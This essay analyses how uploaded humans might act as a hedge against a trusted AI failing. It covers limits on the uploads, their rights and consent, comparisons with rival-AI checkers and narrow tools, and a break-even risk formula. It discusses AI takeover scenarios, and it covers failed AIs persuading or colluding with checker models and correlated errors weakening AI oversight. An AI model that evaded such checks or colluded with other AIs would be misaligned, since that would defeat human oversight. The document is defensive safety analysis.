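The choice of equipment could do more than anything else to keep the hedge from looking like an army. McMahon and Slantchev assume in their model that all resources are equally useful against the ruler and against an outside enemy, but they acknowledge that submarines and fighter jets may help in a war without being much use in a coup. The equivalent for the hedge would be working generators at hospitals and switches that disconnect a town's water supply from the AI. With these, the uploads could keep people alive during a failure but couldn't easily govern them. Neither an AI that meant no harm nor a neighbouring country would have much to fear from such equipment.

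The AI and foreign governments would have less reason to strike early if the hedge started small, while people could still run essential services by hand, and then grew on a public timetable. They would have the most reason if a secret hedge suddenly became capable of destroying the AI. Publishing the timetable would help an attacker plan, but secrecy would be worse if a sudden discovery would start a war. Other countries would probably also need their own people in the hedge and some way to confirm that the members' servers held what their owners claimed.

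Everyone outside would need the same evidence about the AI as the uploads had. McMahon and Slantchev find that the dilemma weakens as the ruler's estimate of the threat approaches the general's. There should therefore be records that people outside, who think more slowly, can check, and the uploads' pay shouldn't rise when they report danger. The uploads should also have a good life that they expect to lose if the people they protect are defeated.

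Arrangements like these depend on trust that new partners seldom have. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that governments founded by rebels last unusually long because the leaders and their commanders learned during the fighting that they could share power. Uploads and governments would have no such history. Years of running hospitals and responding to storms together might partly make up for this, especially if the uploads repeatedly took control of something and gave it back.

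A hedge that met all these conditions might still be too weak. In the example with no visible threat, the guards a ruler could safely keep had a 23% chance of beating a serious threat. Treating them well raised that to 50%, and equipment that is useless for a coup could raise it further. Beyond these measures, making the hedge stronger also makes it more dangerous, and people would have to decide how much danger to accept for the added strength before they knew whether the AI would ever fail.

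## Limits on the hedge and the rights of the people in it

A government that accepted some of this danger could still limit what its uploads could do. It might let them block the AI's plans but not give orders, require several of them to agree before acting, or run them at normal speed until somebody raised an alarm. It might also cap their numbers and computing power, replace them after fixed terms, and have biological humans review their decisions. Such limits would make seizing power harder, but they would also slow or weaken the hedge and restrict people who had done nothing wrong.

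### What each limit would cost

| Limit | What it would prevent | What it would cost | Who or what could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A veto but no power to give orders | Uploads governing through the AI | They couldn't run a hospital or make up for something the AI failed to do | Controls that carry out a plan only with approval |
| Authority split among several people | One dangerous person acting alone | Time to agree, and a few members could block a response | A program that counts approvals |
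| Normal speed until an alarm | Centuries of isolation and private planning | Slower detection, and a delay before the uploads speed up | Whoever controls power to the extra computers |
| A cap on copies and computing power | An army of copies | Fewer chances to spot a hidden flaw | Inspectors of data centres and electricity use |
| Fixed terms | A permanent ruling group | Experience, and a risky handover | Passwords and keys that expire |
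| Review by biological humans | Drastic action that nobody outside the team accepts | Hours of clock time | A court or legislature that controls something the uploads need |

Uploads could use a veto for extortion, for example by refusing to approve a vaccine until they got more chips. If each veto lapsed after 24 hours unless a legislature renewed it, the uploads couldn't delay the vaccine for more than a day on their own. Uploads running 1,000 times faster than humans would experience that day as 2.7 years in which to prepare a case that legislators had to read before the veto lapsed. However, somebody who had captured the AI could defeat a justified veto by stopping the legislature from meeting.

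Splitting authority makes misuse harder and obstruction easier. If *k* out of *n* members have to agree before the team can act, *k* dishonest members can misuse its power and *n* − *k* + 1 can block action. In a team of nine that needs seven votes, it would take seven members to misuse the power, but three could prevent a response to a real failure. If the team needed only three votes, those numbers would be reversed. It therefore makes sense to require few votes for asking the AI to pause a project and many for attacking its data centres.

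A team kept at normal speed would notice problems no faster than anyone else. If two officials took twenty minutes to find their keys and release the extra computers, the uploads would lose two weeks of thinking time. An automatic release could avoid that delay. Any alarm might give the uploads ten minutes at full speed, and officials would decide whether to extend it. Ten minutes would be about a week for the uploads, long enough to trace a suspicious order. The rules would have to limit how often this could happen, because otherwise an upload who could set off alarms could get as much extra time as she wanted.

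A cap on computing power would be easiest to enforce while emulation was inefficient. On the earlier estimate of ten million chips, running one person at 1,000 times normal speed would take the output of about ten large reactors, which would be hard to hide. If better software cut the power needed a thousandfold, a rogue team could run a fast copy in an ordinary data centre. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, argue that society would need to be able to govern what happens on any computer that could run a digital mind (their term for both AIs and uploads), even if the computer was privately owned. To protect the owner's privacy, they suggest a digital inspector that reports any crime and then discards its memories of the inspection, though people would have to trust the inspector too.

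Fixed terms would have to follow the uploads' own time, because five calendar years would be 5,000 years for an upload running at full speed. But a term of four years in the upload's own time would last only 35 hours on the calendar, so the hedge would need a constant supply of successors. The AI could also wait for a handover, when the new uploads would know least.

Biological reviewers could examine a reversible act after the uploads had carried it out, but they would want to review an irreversible one first. The uploads would then have to keep the situation under control for hours while they waited for approval. Bostrom and Shulman mention a faster reviewer, an earlier saved state of the same mind that could approve or veto later changes to it. An engineer's earlier self could do this at machine speed, but she would miss any fault already present when the operators saved her.

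### Who would enforce the limits

The trusted AI is the obvious enforcer because it could notice a breach within seconds, but the hedge would then depend on the AI it was supposed to check, as it would with an AI-run legal system for uploads. Uploads could police one another, but they might go wrong together, and biological humans would usually be too slow.

The most reliable limits would probably be those that stay in force until somebody lifts them. Extra computers could be left unplugged until officials connected them, and an upload's access to weapons could expire unless officials renewed it. But if a disaster killed or cut off the officials, the uploads would lose their authority just when people most needed them. Access needed to keep hospitals running could therefore last for months without renewal, while access to weapons lasted for hours.

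Some limits would still rely on software, and both the AI and the uploads might be better programmers than the people writing it. Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar problem, in which rival governments want an AI to enforce a treaty but fear it could contain hidden functions. They suggest that the less capable side could design the enforcer and the more capable side inspect it. Here, biological human engineers could probably write a program that counts approvals and checks a clock. An inspector that found an accidental flaw might keep quiet and use it later, but if the AI and the uploads both inspected the program, each would have a reason to report flaws that the other could exploit.

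Punishment would be a weak substitute for any of this. As Bostrom and Shulman point out, the threat of personal punishment doesn't deter members of a group who are willing to sacrifice themselves for its goals. An upload with copies elsewhere might not much mind losing one of them. Punishing every copy for what one did might deter her, but most of those punished would be innocent.

### Safety measures as mistreatment

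In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She begins as an incoherent average of their brains and becomes a working mind only after millions of subjective years of adjustment. To test whether she is safe, the company tricks her into thinking that she has escaped and gives her apparent opportunities to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. When she makes a choice it dislikes, the company erases her memory, alters her brain and tests her again.

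Bradley and Saad list ten ways the company plausibly wrongs Emma. It creates her for its own purposes, destroys many copies of her and makes her suffer. It deceives her, brainwashes her, spies on her, exploits her labour and confines her. It also stunts her abilities and gives her no political say. They think anyone who tries to make an emulation safe has to avoid or justify each of these wrongs, though they don't claim that it's impossible to make one safe without mistreating it.

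Several safeguards proposed for the hedge could violate the rights of the people in it. Staging a false crisis to test whether an upload will hand back control deceives her. Reading her software is surveillance, isolating her computer confines her, and forbidding her to improve herself stunts her development. Restarting her from a checkpoint may amount to destroying her.

A government might claim self-defence, since an upload with access to the grid could do terrible harm. Bradley and Saad argue that Emma's makers cannot claim self-defence, because they knew the danger when they created her. A government that gave an uploaded engineer speed and weapons would be in much the same position.

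It might instead argue that mistreating a few uploads is better than risking everybody else. One commenter on Dearnaley's *3. Uploading* would accept editing and controlling an uploaded human if humanity's survival depended on it, but called the idea "pretty dystopian". Bradley and Saad are suspicious of such arguments because people have often used them to excuse atrocities against outsiders. The argument is also weaker for the hedge than for an emergency, because the AI would seem to be working perfectly and might never fail.

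Doubts about whether uploads are conscious would do little to help the government justify how it treats them. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to put the chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests at 50% or more, and argue that her treatment would need justifying even if the chance were 1%. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, go further and argue that a being could be a person without being conscious. They rely on the philosopher John Rawls's test, which asks whether someone has a sense of justice and can form and pursue their own idea of a good life. They are writing about AI systems, but the test also raises a problem for the hedge. The people in it would be selected for their sense of justice, so the government could hardly deny that they had one.

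### Volunteers, soldiers and copies

An uploaded engineer would have one advantage over Emma, since she could consider the terms for months before her scan and refuse them. The company couldn't ask Emma's permission before shaping her values, because she didn't exist yet.

Soldiers and astronauts already accept terms like these. A soldier can't quit mid-battle, an astronaut can't go home early because she is lonely, and both accept close monitoring and a risk of death. They also take part in drills, sometimes without knowing whether the emergency is real, so the engineer could presumably agree in advance to occasional deception. If society admires people who accept such duties for others' sake, it is hard to see why it should forbid the engineer from accepting them.

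But soldiers and astronauts expect to return to a life outside the job. If the operators would delete a copy for resigning, she isn't free to resign, and her consent would be poor evidence that the terms were fair. The threat would also make her a worse guard, because she might do anything to please the operators, including agreeing with an AI they trust.

Copying also weakens the protection that consent gives. Bostrom and Shulman say that a mind capable of informed consent shouldn't have to work without giving it, but that consent may not protect anyone if an unusually compliant person can be copied into an enormous underclass. If 99 out of 100 volunteers refuse to serve as guards without a right to leave, and the operators make ten thousand copies of the one who accepts, every guard will have consented to terms that almost all the volunteers rejected.

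Whether consent given before the scan binds a later copy probably depends on how long the copy has lived. A new copy remembers signing the agreement and why she signed it, so she seems about as bound as anyone is the morning after signing a contract. It is much less plausible that the signature still binds her after three centuries. Bradley and Saad note that consent at one stage does not guarantee consent later if the mind has changed a great deal. They also want stronger evidence of consent when the person consenting bears the harm and others benefit, as when somebody donates a kidney to a stranger.

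Standby can make an agreement out of date even if the upload doesn't change. An uploaded engineer feels nothing while paused, but her parents may die and her children may grow older than she is. The government she agreed to protect may also become a dictatorship. She would need a chance to refuse after waking, and honest information from somebody other than the people who woke her.

### Retirement, storage and deletion

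The operators could make resignation a real option by promising every copy a life after the job. If computing power rises in proportion to speed, an upload who worked at a thousand times normal speed would need only a thousandth as many chips when she retired to normal speed. The total number of chips needed for retired copies would depend on how often the operators replaced the working one.

| Length of a shift | Copies retiring from one post in a year | Chips needed to run them all, compared with the post |
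|---|---|---|
| 3.6 seconds | 8.8 million | 8,800 times as many |
| 10 minutes | 53,000 | 53 times as many |
| 100 minutes | 5,300 | 5.3 times as many |
| 1 day | 365 | 0.37 times as many |

These are only the first year's retirees. Short shifts give each copy little time to drift, but they would make it far too expensive to retire every copy. The operators could afford to retire every copy after a day-long shift, at least for a few years, but each would have had 2.7 subjective years to change.

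Storing copies of uploads would be cheaper than running them. Bostrom and Shulman recommend saving the final states of the most advanced present AIs so that people could later revive them and improve their lives, and suggest spending perhaps 0.1% of the running budget on it. On the earlier estimate of 15 to 30 kilobytes a neuron, an upload's saved state would take up 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, although the operators might need to keep only what had changed since her last checkpoint. Storing an upload is better than deleting her only if she has a real prospect of being restarted. Bradley and Saad ask what would ensure that nobody eventually destroyed the backups.

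How bad it is to delete a copy depends partly on what the copy loses. A copy deleted after an hour loses only an hour of memories, which some volunteers would accept. A copy deleted after 2.7 years would lose friendships, and perhaps opinions that the person in the checkpoint wouldn't recognise. But *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) suggests that very short-lived minds could have an unusually strong claim to more life, since they die young when they could have lived much longer. The easiest policy to defend would be to delete copies after short shifts if the volunteers had understood and accepted this beforehand, and to offer retirement after long ones.

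Deleting an upload might be less serious if an identical copy exists elsewhere. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) asks whether living exactly the same life *N* times is worth *N* times as much as living it once. His thought experiment isolates the emulations so that they never diverge. But guards would get different messages from the start, so most deletions would destroy some experiences that no other copy had.

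Some uploads might prefer deletion to storage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility of a right to leave certain conditions permanently, including a ban on reloading copies who had objected to being reloaded. Checkpoints make such a right hard to apply. If an engineer says after a month that she never wants to do this work again, the version of her in an earlier checkpoint has not objected. The operators could restart that version and truthfully report that she was willing. They should at least show her the objection first and ask whether she still agrees to the work.

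The AI could exploit the guards' right to resign by persuading one after another to leave. A notice period and a reserve of different people would reduce this risk but not remove it. The alternative is to force unwilling people to stand guard, which is unfair to them and probably dangerous for everyone else.

### Votes for people who can be copied

Suppose one side is losing an election by a million votes. If every copy of an upload had a vote, a rich supporter could start just over a million copies of a loyal upload on the morning of the election and win. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that support any cause, society will have to either change one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. A commenter on *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of democracy among uploaded humans, objected that giving every copy a vote would severely restrict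 legal copying, but thought the alternative was a huge majority without votes.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. Dearnaley makes a similar proposal, but would also share one set of human rights among the copies. An engineer and 999 copies could each cast a thousandth of a vote, but they couldn't divide a right not to be tortured. Each copy can suffer, so each needs full protection.

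Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that artificial persons would be full members of society but shouldn't automatically have the same rights and duties as humans, partly because they could split, merge and return to earlier states. Uploads could do these things too, so copies of one person might each have equal protection from harm but share a single vote.

Even sharing a vote could be unfair to the guards. If the government made 999 copies of an engineer, her vote would shrink to a thousandth because she had volunteered for public service. A cap on copies would allow a simpler rule. A few hundred long-term guards could each have a full vote without much effect on an electorate of millions, while temporary copies shared one. The guards' speed would still put them at a disadvantage, because a guard running at full speed would experience 4,000 years between elections held every four years.

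The public might not agree to any of this. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, the median forecast was that half of citizens would want digital minds to have basic protection from harm, and that 30% would support civil rights as well. Uploaded guards might therefore be protecting people who mostly wouldn't give them a vote. That would give the guards less reason to be loyal, and good candidates less reason to volunteer. But giving uploads more rights wouldn't always make the hedge safer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. For instance, an upload who owned property could rent extra computers.

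### Guardians in a democracy

The guards' votes would matter much less than their power to overrule the AI that an elected government relied on. Democracies let unelected judges overturn laws without giving up self-government, because judges have a limited job, elected politicians usually help to choose them, and voters can change the constitution. A permanent institution of uploads could meet similar conditions if its members changed and the public could abolish it. If the same people stayed in it permanently, living for thousands of years between elections and interpreting their own powers, they would be much closer to a ruling class.

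Bostrom and Shulman want several parts of society to share control of any autonomous AI security force, to prevent a coup. The same rule would suit a force of uploaded humans. A legislature could choose some members, and courts or other countries could choose the rest, so that a president couldn't fill the force with loyal followers.

The hardest question is how easily voters should be able to dismiss the guards. If a simple majority could dismiss them immediately, an AI that had drifted or come under somebody's control might persuade people to vote its guards out. But guards whom nobody could dismiss would be rulers. As one compromise, a legislature could suspend their access to weapons at once, but abolishing the institution would require votes in two successive elections. Until the second vote, the guards could still inspect the AI and publish what they found.

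## Other safeguards and when this one is worth having

A government could avoid the problem of dismissing its uploaded guards by never creating any. It could instead have AIs from different developers check one another, or give biological humans brain interfaces or higher intelligence. It could also equip ordinary institutions with AI tools that each do one job, or limit how much it entrusts to any one AI. The table compares these options with the hedge.

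| Safeguard | Speed | Independence from the trusted AI | Human values | Danger of misuse | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded humans | Perhaps 1,000 times human speed, at enormous cost in chips | Poor if the AI helped to build them | Arrive with the copy but may change | High | A simulated fly |
| Separately developed AIs | As fast as the trusted AI | Partial, because their errors overlap | Developers have to instil them | High if they are strong enough to stop the AI | Already in use |
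| People with implants or enhanced intelligence | Close to human speed | Good, unless the AI writes the implant's software | Present from the start | Moderate | A few hundred patients with implants |
| Institutions with narrow tools | Hours to months, though automatic cut-offs are instant | Good while officials have their own information | As good as the institution | Familiar | Partly in place |
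| Less power for any one AI | Works before the failure | Good unless the AIs share a flaw | Leaves more decisions to people | Low | Possible now but costly to keep up |

### AIs that check one another

An AI from a rival developer could read the trusted AI's orders as fast as they came out. The main doubt is whether it would notice anything the trusted AI had missed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models overlapped more, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend, and adds that AI judges give higher marks to models that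 resemble them. The AIs good enough to check a trusted AI may therefore be the most likely to share its mistakes.

Taking a vote doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the others outvoted it too often. Other AIs might therefore be more useful if each could raise an alarm alone, although that would also produce more false alarms.

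Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had three companies' models forecast 568 events that had already happened or failed to happen. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 would mean that they were unrelated and 1 that they rose and fell together. Earlier research puts the figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. If *n* forecasters make errors of similar size with correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

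*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

At an error correlation of 0.77, three models count as 1.2 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that above 1.3. At 0.2, three people count as 2.1 independent people, and a large crowd approaches 5. The gap may be smaller than these figures suggest, because an unlikely event makes everyone wrong in the same direction and because the human figure comes from other studies. The models were also old by 2026.

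Other evidence is more encouraging. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far ten models' answers deviated on 62 tasks. Most of the weaker models went wrong together, but the deviations of the best two, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12. In Spiro's test, however, models from those two families had a correlation of 0.74, so the overlap seems to depend a lot on the task and the version.

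In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code and documents written by an AI model. Two fresh reviews by the same model caught 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with a review by another company's model raised the figure to 56.7%. However, this wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The mixed pair still missed more than 40% of the errors.

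Nobody in these experiments was trying to fool the checker. A failed AI might persuade the other AIs or make a deal with them, and an AI strong enough to remove the failed one could also take its place. Rival AIs are still the obvious safeguard to try first, because they already exist, they are fast, and a second opinion from one costs far less than emulating a person.

### People with implants or enhanced minds

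Brain interfaces have become useful to people who can't speak or move. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) describes Casey Harrell, who has ALS, a disease that causes paralysis. Over almost 23 months, he used a speech implant for more than 3,800 hours, mostly at home, and rated 79% of its sentences as correct or mostly correct. The Next Web's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* gives his average speed as 56 words a minute. Smithsonian Magazine's *An experimental brain implant allows people with paralysis to type their thoughts* reports that another implant let a man with ALS type 22 words a minute, while an able-bodied person his age texts at about 27.

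These devices bring people closer to ordinary human speed, but they don't make anyone think faster. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) discusses a survey by Zheng and Meister, which found that people process task-relevant information at about 10 bits a second, whether they are typing, moving, perceiving or remembering. Some users of Neuralink's implants already reach 8 to 10 bits a second, the range for an able-bodied person with a mouse, according to company figures in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). Pointing out one bad instruction among ten thousand takes only log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13 bits, or a little over a second at that rate. An engineer would spend nearly all their time reading the instructions and thinking about them, and an implant that moves a cursor doesn't speed that up.

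Only hundreds of people have these implants, according to *What makes brain implants more than just a sci-fi fantasy* by Swetlitz, Rai and Tong. In March 2026 China approved a surgically implanted brain interface for clinical use. *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*, by Chu, describes it as the first invasive system in the world to get such approval. In November, American regulators let Neuralink begin a pivotal trial, which a company normally needs before it can apply to sell a device. *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, by Silverman, reports that the company has worked with more than 30 participants and that its device is still investigational.

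More intelligent people might understand the AI's plans better, even thinking at normal speed. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025) expects that amplifying human intelligence would reduce the danger from AI, but invites counterarguments. One approach is to alter or select the genes of future children. *SFF's HSEE grant round* favours this as likely to work, but concedes that it can't help anyone alive today and is harder to refine by trial and error than engineering methods. *FAQ*, which defends the same approach, addresses the common objection that powerful AI will probably arrive within a decade or two, before the children grow up.

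The objection has less force against a reserve for use after the AI is in charge, since the children would only have to grow up before the AI failed. Uploads might not arrive any sooner. A commenter on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* cites a prediction market that gave brain emulation a 48% chance by 2039, but someone points out in reply that such markets are weak evidence about distant events. Enhanced people would also be less dangerous than uploads, because they would sleep, age and live among everyone else. But they would think at ordinary speed, so although they could audit an AI for drift, they would be far too slow to stop a sudden attack on the grid.

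### Ordinary institutions with narrow tools

A grid regulator could fit a relay that disconnects a laboratory when it draws more than its allotted power. The relay would act in a fraction of a second and would need no information about what the laboratory was making. In the recurring example, it might have stopped the diversion forty minutes before the engineer noticed. It might also have cut power to a laboratory making a vaccine, and an AI that knew the limit could stay just below it. Even so, this simple device would do part of the work that, in the hedge, requires minds running at a thousand times normal speed.

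Software can do more of the checking if the AI has to submit its work in a form that suits the software. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that smaller, openly available models could check proofs almost as well as the best models when given several narrow instructions, each covering one kind of check. Instructions tuned on one model also improved the others. A regulator could demand a proof that a new switching plan wouldn't overload any line, and check it with tools much weaker than the trusted AI. But such a proof couldn't show that people would be glad to have what the laboratory made.

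Institutions would also bring human variety. In the experiments in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), people's choices varied much more than language models' when nobody had a reason to agree or disagree. Officials could lose this advantage if they all consulted the same AI. Spiro looked for signs of such a loss on the forecasting site Metaculus, using 179 questions open both before and after ChatGPT's release. People's forecasts did move towards the models', but apparently because both were getting closer to the truth. This is weak reassurance, since Metaculus users are unusually skilled and the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Officials who had relied on a trusted AI for ten years would probably find it harder to disagree with.

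### Handing less to any one AI

The other option is to make each failure smaller. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a few models already support services in health care, finance and education, so a fault in one can spread to everything that depends on it. If five AIs each ran a fifth of a country's grid, the failure of one would black out only that fifth. The other four could help restore power, and engineers would keep some practice at running the grid without any particular AI.

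Businesses already do something similar. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that most developers of AI applications keep "hot backups" with other providers, ready to take over if one fails. This works well when a provider's computers go down, but a backup with the same blind spot would repeat the mistake. Splitting the grid among five AIs would likewise do little if the same trick worked on all five.

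The limit would also require large sacrifices. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe a "safety tax", which is whatever people give up to make a system safe, often some of its performance. As an extreme example, they say that nobody could persuade the world to build only AI as weak as that of 2010. A single AI might run the grid, the hospitals and the laboratories better than five could, and the limit would look more wasteful with each year that passed without a failure. Still, it would not need fast guards or accurate alarms. It would also ease a worry Buterin raised on 80,000 Hours, that giving one organisation all the power for the sake of safety could create a "Big Brother" nobody could escape.

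### Why start with humans?

The hedge now needs committees of uploads, tests for drift, programs that count approvals and reviewers who watch the guards. Sceptics ask why people shouldn't use such methods on some other kind of mind, if the methods can make an uploaded human safe. Designers could begin with the simplest network that does the job, then use separate networks to check its work for hostile messages or sabotaged code. The first network would have no channel for coordinating with the networks that check it.

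A brain would be a poor starting point for a system that keeps the part proposing an action separate from the parts checking it. Its parts are connected in so many ways, including through hormones, that nobody could cleanly separate them. People also talk themselves into things they know are wrong. An emulation would probably be slower and more expensive than an AI designed for the same task, and its builders might patch and enhance it until it was just an inefficient new AI.

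Some supporters of uploading answer that they would identify more with a human mind. This may explain why they would prefer a human guardian, but it doesn't show that one would keep them safer.

A better answer is that the copy already has human values, so nobody has to specify them. A network that checks for sabotaged code needs a definition of sabotage, and no one can write a complete definition of a future worth having. The uploaded engineer would know not to cut a hospital's power to meet an efficiency target for the grid, even if no rule mentioned it. Her builders could also judge their work by comparing her with the woman they had copied. The committees would then have the easier task of restraining people whose values were already roughly right.

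This reply depends on the copy being faithful and staying that way. It also exaggerates the contrast, because language models learn a great deal about human values from human writing, without anyone specifying those values. And the hedge starts with an AI that people believe they have already aligned. If their method worked, they could use it again to make an AI guard.

If the alignment method had a hidden flaw, however, the AI guard would probably share it. I think this is the strongest reason to start with humans, because an upload's values don't come from that method. Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques and tentatively conclude that many of the techniques' weaknesses overlap. They suggest that research should often favour a less reliable technique that fails under different conditions. An uploaded human might be such a safeguard, but she would lose much of this advantage if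 the trusted AI built her.

### When the hedge lowers the risk

As before, let *p* be the chance that the AI fails, *b* the share of those failures that also disable the hedge, and *q* the chance that the hedge fails for unrelated reasons. Also let *r* be the share of AI failures that other safeguards already stop, and *h* the chance that the hedge causes a comparable disaster, such as a coup or a war, when the AI has not failed.

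Without the hedge, the chance of disaster is *p* × (1 − *r*). With it, the chance is

*p* × (1 − *r*) × [*b* + (1 − *b*) × *q*] + (1 − *p*) × *h*

Subtracting one from the other shows that the hedge lowers the risk when

*p* × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *b*) × (1 − *q*) > (1 − *p*) × *h*

The left side is the chance of a failure that only the hedge would stop, and the right side is the chance of a disaster that only the hedge would cause. The value of *q* should include the chance that the uploads defeat a failed AI and then keep its power.

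Suppose that *p* is 5%, *b* is 60%, *q* is 30% and there are no other safeguards. The left side is 1.4%, and dividing it by 0.95 gives a break-even *h* of about 1.5%. A hedge more likely than that to cause a disaster does more harm than good. The table changes one input at a time, and all the values are illustrative.

| Change from the starting values | Break-even *h* |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5% |
| AI less likely to fail (*p* = 1%) | 0.3% |
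| AI more likely to fail (*p* = 10%) | 3.1% |
| Other safeguards stop half of failures (*r* = 50%) | 0.7% |
| Other safeguards stop most failures (*r* = 90%) | 0.15% |
| Hedge well separated from the AI (*b* = 20%) | 2.9% |
| Hedge poorly separated from the AI (*b* = 90%) | 0.4% |
| Hedge never fails for reasons of its own (*q* = 0) | 2.1% |

The chance that the AI fails and the share of failures that other safeguards stop matter most, since either could plausibly be ten times better or worse than anyone's guess. As before, separating the hedge from the AI matters more than making the uploads more reliable, which may also raise *h* if it means making them stronger. Cutting *q* from 30% to 10% raises the break-even *h* from 1.5% to 1.9%, so it is worthwhile only if the extra strength adds less than about 0.4 percentage points to *h*.

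Published guesses about *p* are of limited help. On 80,000 Hours in 2024, Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI at 8% or 9%, which would allow an *h* of nearly 3%. But he was estimating the danger from AI in general, and people would presumably give control of the world only to an AI they thought much safer. If *p* were 0.1%, the hedge's chance of causing a disaster would have to be below about one in 3,600. The people most willing to rely on an AI therefore have the least reason to build a hedge against it, unless they doubt their own judgement of its safety.

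There is little evidence about *r* either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that many controls for advanced AI lack sustained evidence from real use. If rival AIs, institutions and limits on reliance each independently stopped 30% of failures, together they would stop about 66%, and the break-even *h* would fall to 0.5%.

A hedge that passes the test may still not be the best use of the money. With the starting values, safeguards that stopped half of all failures would cut the risk from 5% to 2.5%, while a completely harmless hedge would cut it only to 3.6%. Running one fast upload might also take ten million chips.

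### Changing the assumptions

The test treats all disasters as equally bad. If they aren't, the break-even *h* should be multiplied by the harm from an AI failure divided by the harm from a disaster the hedge causes. With the starting values, a reader can accept an *h* of up to 2.9% if they think a takeover by uploads would be half as bad as one by the AI, but only 1.0% if they think it would be one and a half times as bad.

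The test also assumes that the other safeguards and the hedge fail independently. Suppose half of AI failures are easy to spot and half are hard. The other safeguards stop all the easy ones and none of the hard ones, so *r* is 50%. If 30% of the easy failures and 90% of the hard ones would disable the hedge, *b* is still 60% on average, and the formula still gives a break-even *h* of 0.7%. But only hard failures are left for the hedge to stop, and it survives one in ten of those, so the true break-even *h* is 0.2%. If 90% of the easy failures and 30% of the hard ones would disable the hedge, it would be 1.3%. Designers should therefore ask how well uploads would handle the failures that the other safeguards miss.

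*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against combining different routes to catastrophe in one universal risk equation, because misaligned AI and harmful human use may have different causes or need different safeguards. That is a fair criticism of using a single *p*. It would be better to calculate the left side separately for drift, error and subversion and add the results, though this would require three times as many guesses.

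The test covers a single period. If the chances stay the same every year, it can be applied to one year and the answer won't change with time. With a yearly *p* of 0.5%, no other safeguards and the same *b* and *q*, the break-even *h* is about 0.14% a year. Over ten years without the hedge, the chance of disaster is 4.9%. A hedge with an *h* of 0.1% a year lowers this to 4.5%, while one with an *h* of 0.2% a year raises it to 5.5%.

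The chances probably wouldn't stay constant, because the hedge might be most dangerous while people were setting it up. Suppose creating it carries a one-off 1% risk of disaster and *h* is only 0.05% a year afterwards. The hedge would lower the yearly risk by about 0.09 percentage points, so it would take about eleven years to make up for that initial risk. It would take longer if the uploads became less trustworthy with age, or if attackers gradually learned what the uploads had in common with the AI.
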